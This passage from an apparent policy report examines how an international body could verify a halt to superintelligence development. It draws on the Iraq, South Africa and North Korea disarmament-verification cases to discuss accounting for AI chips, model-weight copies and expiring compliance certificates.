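*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model across many chips and save unfinished versions. Inspectors who watch a state shred every drive in a data centre still cannot tell whether an engineer took one home a year earlier. A memory wipe has the same limitation, because it clears only the machines that inspectors know about.

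Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold one of those large open models. A state could therefore run a banned model at a site too small for the draft agreement to monitor or for any published search method to find.

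The agency could make a narrower finding, that no monitored chip was running the banned model and that inspectors had found no unmonitored site large enough to run it for thousands of users. For monitored chips, it could require hardware that runs only approved models. Scher compares this with copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

The danger of a surviving copy depends on what the model can do. If it is weaker than models anyone can download, the agency could reasonably ignore it. A model that can do AI research is much more dangerous, because it could help find the cheaper training methods that the research ban is meant to prevent. Barnett concludes that governments should stop such a model from being trained, because controlling it afterwards may be prohibitively difficult.

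### Why a certificate ages

Suppose the agency certifies that a country has no hidden site with 10,000 or more chips, a threshold chosen because a smaller site would take too long to train a dangerous model. That finding becomes less reassuring as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a site with 10,000/*r*^*t* chips can do what once took 10,000. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, as it has historically been estimated to do, that is about 370 chips after three years.

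The threefold figure comes from an analysis of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the underlying result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Newer estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives a much lower figure. For that estimate, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025.

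| Source of estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Equivalent of 10,000 chips after three years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh, small runs | 1.57-fold | 2,600 | 14 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1,100 | 9 years |
| Historical estimate | 3-fold | 370 | 6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10 | 3 years |

None of these figures quite fits a hidden project. The lowest comes from runs of at most 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the draft's training limit, and leaves out improvements made after the first stage of training. The highest relies on sparse data about large models from companies that could scale up freely. Epoch AI also warns that the gains may come more from better training data than from better algorithms. In the small runs, data improvements reduced the computing needed twelvefold over six years, compared with less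 than fourfold for improvements to the models. The draft's list of restricted research does not explicitly include training data, and Scher expects improvements in data to be hard to detect.

A state might not need to do research if it can steal another developer's methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same ability. In the most extreme case, a state that stole the most efficient developer's methods could do with about 160 chips what had previously taken it 10,000.

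An effective research ban would considerably slow the fall in the computing needed to get the same result. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would drop to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at a tenth of the effort the computing needed would fall by only about 10% a year. After three years, a site would still need about 7,200 chips to match what 10,000 could do at the start. But the ban has to hold everywhere, because the target state could use a method discovered in any other country.

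The agency should therefore put an expiry date on the certificate, along with the size of site it searched for. To renew it, inspectors would have to search for smaller sites or show that training methods had hardly improved. If the threefold rate continued, they would soon have to look for sites too small to find, so renewal would depend mostly on evidence about research.

### Privacy and scientific freedom

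The draft forbids members to fund, teach, publish or supervise banned research, which would affect universities far more than a limit on chips would. The nearest precedent for this ban is the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine violates free speech. A ban on AI methods would be harder to confine to dangerous models, because a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may do the same for a useful one.

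Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the agreement's powers, but argue that superintelligence would be worse for freedom because it might give unrivalled power to perhaps one to ten people. This is a strong argument for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but researchers would still be at risk if their government used the interviews to identify dissidents. Scher warns that checks without safeguards could lead to political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. People in the target state would also have reason to fear the inspectors, because under the draft the American and Chinese governments receive whatever the inspectors learn.

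Whistleblower channels are much less intrusive than software that monitors people's work computers. The number of people monitored also matters, and there is a strong case for limiting close monitoring to a few thousand specialists, even if that means missing some amateurs. The monitoring could last for decades because the certificate needs renewing.

Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so they would have less reason to sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 billion a year. The payments would also give the researchers a reason to stay in touch with the agency.

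## Iraq, 1991 to 2010: weapons destroyed but not certified as gone

The closest precedent for the certificate in the draft agreement comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations tried to establish that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. By the mid-1990s almost all the weapons were gone, but the Security Council never agreed that they were. It kept most of its sanctions until after the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003.

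### Who had to agree that Iraq had disarmed

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its banned weapons within 15 days, admit inspectors to any site they named, and hand over the weapons for destruction under international supervision. The timetable allowed 45 days to draw up a plan and another 45 for Iraq to give up the weapons, so the Council evidently expected disarmament to take months.

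The Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and two paragraphs of the resolution governed how the ban would end. Under paragraph 21, the Council would consider easing the restrictions on Iraq's imports every sixty days "in the light of the policies and practices of the Government ...", including its compliance with all relevant resolutions. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraq's exports, mostly oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme to compensate victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps in paragraphs 8 to 13.

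Paragraph 22 thus had a fixed list of conditions, while paragraph 21 allowed a government to object to almost anything Iraq did. The draft agreement on superintelligence has a similar pair of tests in separate paragraphs, one for whether the activity has ceased and one for whether the threat has.

Even the fixed list depended on "Council agreement". Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Because the embargo had no expiry date, it would continue until the Council voted to end it, and the United States could prevent that alone. Lawyers call this a reverse veto. The inspectors could only report, whereas under the later nuclear deal with Iran, the inspectors' report triggered sanctions relief automatically. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025), which is based partly on Saddam Hussein's recordings of his own meetings, reports that France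 and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions in steps as Iraq complied, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. The Council never voted on whether Iraq had met paragraph 22.

### How the inspectors counted

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, and the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM checked Iraq's declarations by visiting sites, interviewing staff, studying documents and asking other governments what their companies had sold. It then drew up a material balance for each type of weapon:

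unaccounted for = (made + imported) − used − verifiably destroyed − still in hand

By the end of 1998, UNSCOM had supervised or certified the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agents and about 4,000 tonnes of their ingredients. These totals come from the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), the report of an expert panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim.

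But Iraq had destroyed many other weapons without telling anyone. It had kept two-thirds of its operational missiles after accepting the ceasefire terms, and it denied having any biological or nuclear weapons programme. In the summer of 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industries, ordered his staff to destroy the hidden stocks, and they destroyed most of the records too. Iraq admitted this in March 1992. Its officials later told inspectors that they had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process" (UNMOVIC, *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, 2003).

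The inspectors had the most success with the missiles. Iraq had imported 819 missiles of the banned types, all from one supplier, which gave UNSCOM its delivery records and the engines' serial numbers. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), the commission's last full account of its work, traces them as follows.

| What happened to the imported missiles | Number | Main evidence |
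|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents, some independently confirmed |
| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents, some independently confirmed |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, nearly all independently confirmed |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors were present |
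| Destroyed secretly, July and October 1991 | 85 | Engine remains from 83 missiles |
| Total | 819 | |

Inspectors had to dig up the burial sites in 1996 and 1997 to find those engine remains. In November 1997 the commission's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles were accounted for.

Other weapons were harder to account for. Iraq said it had destroyed more than 1,000 R-400 bombs, but about 500 were too badly damaged to count, so UNSCOM asked what had become of their parachute tail sections. To check the missile engines that Iraq had tried to build itself, inspectors compared the estimated weight of the parts with the weight of the ingots and scrap that Iraq showed them, and found only a rough match. Iraq also reported losing 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent soon after the war, and argued that they no longer mattered because the agent would have decayed.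 Inspectors then found a dozen similar shells at an old storage site, and the mustard in them was still 94% to 97% pure.

A balance can also fail because the opening figure is wrong. In July 1998 an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document back, but UNSCOM now had to account for about 6,000 more bombs. UNSCOM could not draw up a balance for biological weapons at all, because it had no reliable figures for how much Iraq had made or destroyed.

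### The defection of Hussein Kamel

In June 1995 UNSCOM came close to clearing Iraq on missiles and chemical weapons. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, UNSCOM reported that it had a good overall picture of both programmes, that Iraq had disposed of their essential elements, and that the remaining uncertainties did not look like an effort to hide banned weapons. But Iraq had still not given a credible account of its biological work. On 1 July it admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

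Kamel fled to Jordan in August and began talking to UN inspectors. The Iraqi government, unsure what he would reveal, admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and led inspectors to boxes of documents at his chicken farm. The documents showed that Iraq had misled UNSCOM for four years. UNSCOM withdrew its earlier favourable findings, most of which it had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

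Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons, but this part of the interview did not become public until 2003. UNSCOM's June report had therefore been roughly right about the missiles and chemical stocks, although much of its evidence was false and UNSCOM could not have known that the report was right. After catching Iraq in such a large lie, UNSCOM stopped accepting any claim without documents or physical remains, much of which Iraq had burned or buried.

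### A nuclear finding that changed nothing

The IAEA got further with the nuclear programme. By October 1997 it had assembled a "technically coherent picture" of the programme, from uranium purchases to warhead design. It had removed the last weapon-usable material from Iraq in February 1994, and it found no sign that Iraq still had a practical ability to make more. Five matters remained open, including gaps in the technical documents. The IAEA (1997) said that settling them "would provide further assurance" that the picture was complete, but it could begin long-term monitoring without the answers.

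Inspectors could hardly have hoped for a better result in a country that had run a secret bomb programme. But it brought Iraq no relief, because paragraph 22 required the Council to agree on every category of weapon at once.

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, since the resolution required Iraq to make a full disclosure and inspectors to check it. Iraq then stopped cooperating, resumed in November under threat of attack, and obstructed the inspectors again. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff on 16 December, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The strikes were meant to help UNSCOM finish its work, but the Acronym Institute judged that they had ended any prospect of inspections that might have certified Iraq as disarmed. Iraq did not let inspectors back for almost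 four years.

### From lifting sanctions to suspending them

Amorim's panel met in early 1999 to resolve the deadlock. It judged that inspectors had eliminated most of the banned programmes and that further investigation was bringing diminishing returns. No inspection of a whole country could prove that small, easily hidden objects were absent, and the panel repeated the inspectors' view that deciding how much uncertainty to accept was "a policy judgement". It suggested tougher long-term monitoring, in which inspectors would look for new weapons work while still investigating unresolved questions about the old programmes.

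The Security Council turned this into Resolution 1284 in December 1999. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, and offered Iraq new terms. The Council intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days after the new monitoring was running and made progress on the "key remaining disarmament tasks". Eleven members voted in favour and none against, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* noted that the Council had not defined either quoted phrase.

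The new test was easier to pass because it required cooperation and progress instead of completion, but the relief it offered was less secure. Under paragraph 22, once the Council had lifted the ban on Iraqi exports, any permanent member could have vetoed reimposing it. Under Resolution 1284, the Council had to renew the relief every four months, so the United States could have ended it by vetoing one renewal. Few oil companies would have built a pipeline on those terms. An expiring certificate for an AI halt would have the same weakness if each renewal needed the votes of both the United States and China.

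Iraq rejected the offer. In the terms used earlier, the continuing sanctions were by then largely a false refusal, and ordinary Iraqis suffered as a result. Before the war, Iraq had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. The sanctions exempted food and medicine, but the government needed oil revenue to pay for them.

### What inspectors said in 2003

Inspectors returned in November 2002, as an American invasion force gathered. By mid-February they had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a few empty chemical munitions. Hans Blix, who led them, told the Security Council that many banned items were still unaccounted for, including about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent implied by the 1998 document. According to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003), he said "One must not jump to the conclusion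 that they exist", but did not rule out that they did. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

Iraq was not fully compliant even then. Its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown 183 kilometres in a test, exceeding the 150-kilometre limit, and UNMOVIC was supervising its destruction when the war began. Iraq had named fewer than 132 specialists from its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC knew of more than 325 at a single establishment. Inspectors asked for private interviews with 54 scientists and got 14, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

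Foreign intelligence was little help. Several governments told UNMOVIC that Iraq was making biological agents in lorries, and UNMOVIC considered the reports "reasonably consistent". They agreed largely because they relied on one Iraqi defector, who admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. An agency hunting for hidden data centres could likewise mistake one engineer's story, passed on by three governments, for three independent sources.

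UNMOVIC also tried to give Iraq a fixed target. It sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups and listed what Iraq could do to answer each one, partly to protect Iraq from later demands by inspectors. Blix presented the resulting work programme on 19 March 2003. His staff had left Iraq the day before and the invasion began on the 19th, so the Council took no decision on the programme (Blix, 2003, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*).

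### What was there, and how the mandates ended

The Council lifted the trade sanctions in May 2003, after the invasion had removed the government they were aimed at. The United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, more than a thousand people, to find the weapons, but the group found no stockpiles. Its main report, published in 2004 under the leadership of Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had probably destroyed its biological weapons by 1992. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once the sanctions were gone. A certificate issued in the late 1990s that the activity had ceased would therefore have been largely true, even though Iraq had not given up the intention to resume some of it.

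Even with an occupying army, captured archives and the scientists in custody, the Survey Group lacked the evidence to document that Iraq had destroyed all its biological agents. Some of the missing weapons still existed. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 old chemical warheads, shells and bombs after the invasion. Most were corroded leftovers from the 1980s that Iraq had buried, abandoned or lost track of, and they did not belong to any active programme.

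The Council ended the UN inspectors' mandates in June 2007 with Resolution 1762. Russia abstained and complained that the Council was closing the matter without an official answer on whether Iraq had disarmed. In December 2010, Resolution 1957 removed the remaining weapons restrictions from 1991. By then Iraq had a new government, had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and had signed an additional protocol with the IAEA. The Council ended its measures because it trusted that government's commitments, and it never made the finding that paragraph 22 required.

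### Concealment, bluff and the missing way out

Many people blamed Iraq's concealment for the failure, and it does explain the gap in the evidence. If inspectors had watched the destruction in the summer of 1991, they could have recorded the serial numbers and counted the bombs. Many also say that Saddam was bluffing, and left the world unsure whether he still had the weapons so that Iran would not attack. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out.

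The theory that Saddam was bluffing about having banned weapons fits the other evidence poorly. Iraq repeatedly told the world that it had none, and Pauly found no support for the theory in the recordings. In one of them, made shortly before the inspectors left in 1998, Saddam worries that his own colleagues may think he is still hiding weapons and tells them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

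Pauly thinks Iraq stopped cooperating because its leaders decided that nothing they did would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq's leaders had reason to think so. In May 1991, before the secret destruction, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam held power. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in March 1997 that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that lifting the sanctions had been politically untenable for American leaders.

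The timing supports Pauly's account for the later years. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993 hoping for sanctions relief, got none, and massed troops near Kuwait the following autumn. A CIA review after the 2003 invasion found that major concealment had ended in 1995, yet Iraq cooperated less over the next three years. If Iraq had been obstructing inspectors only to protect weapons, it should have cooperated more once it had no weapons left to protect.

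The theory explains Iraq's behavior in 1991 and 2002 less well. Iraq lied from its first declaration in 1991, before it could have learned much about how the Council would treat honesty. Pauly concedes that the theory cannot explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when an American attack looked likely whatever he did. Pauly also emphasizes Iraq's habit of admitting only what inspectors already knew, but a government that still had weapons would behave the same way. Inspectors had no access to the recordings, so they could not tell from this habit whether Iraq still had weapons.

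The explanations work better together. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes a government that could not get sanctions lifted either by revealing more about its past or by continuing to deny it. Each admission after 1995 answered a question but also reminded the Council how well Iraq had lied. Officials who feared Saddam kept behaving as if they had something to hide, even after he ordered them to cooperate. The United States could respectably cite this concealment when it withheld its agreement, and Iraq had little reason to produce the evidence given stated US policy. If Iraq had destroyed its weapons under supervision in 1991, the sanctions might still have continued, but the United States would have had to defend them when there were few gaps in the record of Iraq's weapons.

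### "Not accounted for" and missing AI chips

"Not accounted for" means that a state's records of what it acquired do not match its records of what became of it. Somebody may have hidden the difference, but somebody may also have miscounted it, lost it, stolen it or destroyed it without recording it. Even honest and powerful governments have such gaps. In 1996 the United States reported that its measured plutonium stocks were 2.8 tonnes smaller than its books showed, and attributed most of the difference to measurement errors and losses in processing.

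A record may be missing because it would reveal a different offence from the one inspectors suspect. UNSCOM wanted documents on more than 500 tonnes of missile fuel that Iraq claimed to have destroyed, since leftover fuel would suggest leftover missiles. According to the CIA review that Pauly cites, Iraq withheld the documents because they would have shown that it had once made its own oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn. An AI developer might likewise hide a delivery record to conceal smuggling or tax fraud.

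AI chips resemble the missiles more than the mustard shells, because both chips and missiles have serial numbers and manufacturers' sales records. If the agency accounted for the same share of 10,000 chips as UNSCOM did of 819 missiles, only about 24 would be missing. But UNSCOM needed more than six years to account for the missiles. It could also recognise an engine that had been buried for five years, whereas nobody has tested a way to identify burned chips.

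Unaccounted-for AI chips would also matter more than Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons did. Two missiles could not have changed the balance of power in the Middle East, but someone with 24 H100s could exceed the draft agreement's post-training limit within months. The risk would not reliably fade with time either. Some nerve agents spoil within months, but a chip kept dry can last for years, and better training methods would meanwhile increase what it could do.

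Model weights are more like Iraq's biological agents, because the agency could not draw up a balance without knowing how many copies existed.

An AI agency could therefore neither treat missing chips as proof of a hidden project, as many governments treated Iraq's missing chemicals, nor dismiss them as bad bookkeeping. In the first weeks after a strike, a frightened government might hastily shred its remaining chips to remove the reason for another attack. Because the draft counts only "verified" destruction, that government would have no way to prove the chips were gone.

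## South Africa, North Korea and Syria: testing whether a declaration was complete

Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons without witnesses and then could not prove that they were gone. South Africa, North Korea and Syria each gave inspectors a declaration of what they had, and the inspectors had to check whether it was complete. In South Africa they found no undeclared nuclear material. North Korea refused the visits that could have shown whether it had left anything out, and went on to build nuclear weapons. Syria gave up a large stock of chemical weapons but kept some, and inspectors were still finding remnants of the programme in November 2026.

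### Reconstructing South Africa's uranium production

Between 1979 and 1989 South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. It then took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Before then, according to *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), IAEA inspectors had regularly visited only a research reactor, a laboratory for handling radioactive material, and a power station. They had not inspected the plant that made the highly enriched uranium for the bombs.

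The treaty obliged South Africa to declare all its nuclear material but not what it had done with that material, so its declaration of October 1991 listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium without mentioning any weapons. The IAEA's member states asked the inspectors to establish whether the list was complete.

An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. It separates this feed into a small enriched product and a large remainder of depleted uranium. The plant cannot create or destroy uranium-235, so the amounts should balance:

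uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

If someone had secretly removed part of the product, the right-hand side would be too small. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the two sides did not match for the pilot plant, which had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989. This did not necessarily mean that anyone had taken uranium. The managers had measured the enriched product carefully, but they had no formal programme for checking measurements of the depleted uranium because it was worth so little.

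Small errors in those measurements can matter a great deal. Suppose a plant turned 100 tonnes of natural uranium into bomb material and just over 99 tonnes of depleted uranium. If the measured share of uranium-235 in the depleted uranium was too low by 0.025 percentage points, about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 would seem to be missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly the amount a state needs for one bomb.

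The inspectors therefore also estimated the plant's output from its operating records. They asked for its registers of feed and product, its operating conditions, the times when each stage was working, and its electricity consumption since 1980. Operators must keep such records for only five years, but many of the South African ones went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors sampled them at random and looked closely at periods when production had risen or fallen. The records were consistent with each other and with the declared output.

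Forged records might have agreed too. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of inspectors' recollections from PNNL, an American national laboratory, describes how the team checked for forgery by taking samples of the records to the FBI and to agencies in other countries. They dated the ink and paper and all got the same result. One inspector, who had helped recreate 15 years of operations with a hand calculator, had never doubted the records, because the operators had personal quirks that would have been very hard to fake.

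In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. It had also inspected Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari desert, where the team saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp inside. Officials said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The team found no evidence of nuclear tests there, and South Africa had never carried one out. But South Africa had sunk two shafts at Vastrap for underground tests. The inspectors visited the site without recognizing its purpose and did not report the shafts until the following year.

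### The disclosure of March 1993

President F. W. de Klerk told parliament on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared that an earlier announcement would lead to confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Demetrius Perricos, a leader of the IAEA team, thought the inspectors would have had to raise the subject if de Klerk had not, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed.

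The inspectors had to establish that South Africa had dismantled every weapon, returned all the uranium, and closed or converted the factories. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they audited each transfer of weapons-grade uranium between the corporation that made it and the arms company that built the bombs. They concluded that the arms company had returned all of it to the corporation before safeguards began.

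The inspectors had less evidence about the weapons themselves. On 17 March, De Klerk had ordered his officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before the announcement. The officials had kept some components, handwritten lists of the parts removed from the deliverable weapons, and logbooks recording how each weapon was built. The numbers on the surviving parts matched the logbooks. But nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration test, or how much natural and depleted uranium had been used in experiments.

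Kelley was the only nuclear weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff and took part in the visits. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) concludes that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have had time to analyse it. But the inspectors also wanted the designs destroyed so that nobody could use them again. They asked South Africa to keep the remaining records for three months, in case they had more questions, and then destroy them. Perricos recalled filling lorries with the papers and burning them in the desert. An agency that asks a state to delete a banned AI model would face a similar conflict, because the logs that show what a project did may also help somebody repeat it.

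The team also had to decide what counted as destroyed. One of its tests was whether rebuilding an item from its remains would be faster or cheaper than making a new one. The draft agreement could use this test for AI chips. A shredded chip would count as destroyed, but a working chip without power would not.

By September 1993 the inspectors had also resolved most of the discrepancy at the pilot plant. They had gone back through thousands of records, including those from periods when the plant was shut down, and studied technical reports on chemical losses specific to its process. They judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared amount of highly enriched uranium. A discrepancy at a larger plant, which made reactor fuel, was still unresolved, but they gave it lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

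### Why the formal conclusion took until 2010

The team reached its main findings within two years of the first inspections, but the IAEA did not formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its report for 2010. Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's representative on the IAEA's board, told the board in 2011 that reaching this conclusion had taken "nearly 18 years" (*Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*).

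Most of the delay seems to have come from accounting work and limited access rather than suspicion. By Kelley's account, the IAEA had officially finished checking the correctness of the first declaration by 1995. Inspectors then spent years estimating how much uranium was in waste drums and contaminated filters. Kelley calls this an accounting problem and saw no sign that the weapons programme would revive. The IAEA also needed the wider access that an additional protocol gives, and South Africa did not adopt one until 2002.

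Even the IAEA's final conclusion, in 2010, was cautious. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* quotes the agency as having found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" in South Africa and 57 other states. An agency with comparable evidence about an AI project could reasonably end protective action after two years and leave the remaining questions to routine monitoring. If it waited for a finding like the one in 2010, the target state might remain under attack or blockade for most of two decades.

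The IAEA would now find it hard to check its own work in South Africa. Kelley reports that in the late 1990s the agency lost the files on its daily operations there, and that when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them.

### North Korea: plutonium that did not match its waste

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The IAEA told the Security Council that North Korea's first declaration, made the following month, listed plutonium it had separated in 1990. The amount was about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactor fuel, and reprocessing extracts it chemically, leaving radioactive waste.

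Inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the waste. If one batch of fuel had produced both, their isotopes should have matched. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes a mismatch, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

The plutonium could also be dated by its americium content. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years, and reprocessing removes the americium that has built up. After *t* years, there are about 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1 atoms of americium-241 for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, or 5 for every 100 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. The inspectors' analysis pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had admitted to only one.

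This showed that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence thought there might be enough for one or two bombs. The waste would have helped inspectors estimate the amount, and American satellite images showed two undeclared structures that looked like waste stores. North Korea had camouflaged them, partly by planting trees. When the IAEA asked to see the sites, North Korea refused, saying they were military.

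In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, demanded a special inspection, which can cover places a state has not declared. North Korea refused that too. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it later suspended its withdrawal. Kelley argues that the IAEA has in practice lost the right to special inspections by hardly ever using it. The right to challenge inspections under the draft agreement could be lost the same way if governments rarely requested them for fear of starting a crisis.

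In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed another source of evidence. Its main reactor held about 8,000 fuel rods, and inspectors wanted to measure selected rods from known positions in the core. This would have shown whether the rods had been there since the reactor started in 1986 or had replaced earlier fuel, from which North Korea could have extracted plutonium. Operators took the rods out without keeping a record of their positions. NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)* notes that this made it impossible to test how much plutonium the country had already produced.

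### A freeze at Yongbyon and enrichment elsewhere

In October 1994, the United States and North Korea reached a compromise known as the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant, most of them at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that were less suitable for making bomb material. It did not have to let the IAEA resolve the question of its past plutonium production until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete. The project never reached that stage, so the question was left unresolved.

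The freeze worked at the facilities it covered. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously, and cameras and seals gave them continuity of knowledge. North Korea separated no plutonium there for eight years, and technicians packed the 8,000 used fuel rods into sealed canisters.

Uranium enrichment is another route to a bomb, and it doesn't require a reactor. North Korea promised South Korea in 1992 that it would not enrich uranium, but the IAEA had no access to places where enrichment might be happening. In the 1990s North Korea began to get help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had supplied nearly two dozen centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

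In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The size of the programme then remains uncertain, and by 2007 American intelligence agencies had only moderate confidence that North Korea was still trying to enrich uranium on a large scale. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

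An inspector could therefore have truthfully certified in every year of the freeze that the known activities at Yongbyon had stopped. That certificate would have met the test in paragraph 7 of the draft agreement if "the relevant activities" meant the plutonium work, but not if the phrase covered every route to a bomb. The same ambiguity could arise with AI if inspectors confirmed that a state had stopped all large training runs while a small team elsewhere used an existing model to look for more efficient training methods.

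The freeze also left the country able to restart. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, restarted the reactor within about two months and reprocessed the stored fuel rods during 2003. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The draft agreement similarly leaves AI chips in place under monitoring, and a state that expelled inspectors could switch them back on in far less time.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

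American intelligence suspected the wrong hidden site during the freeze. Satellites had detected a large underground excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon, and some analysts thought North Korea was building a reactor or a reprocessing plant there. The press reported the story in August 1998. North Korea at first asked for $300 million to let Americans see the site. After months of negotiation it agreed to a visit. The United States announced food aid at about the same time but denied that the aid was payment for access.

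An American team inspected the site in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished complex of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant and was not suitable for a plutonium reactor. A second visit a year later found nothing new. Nobody outside North Korea has firmly established what the tunnels were for.

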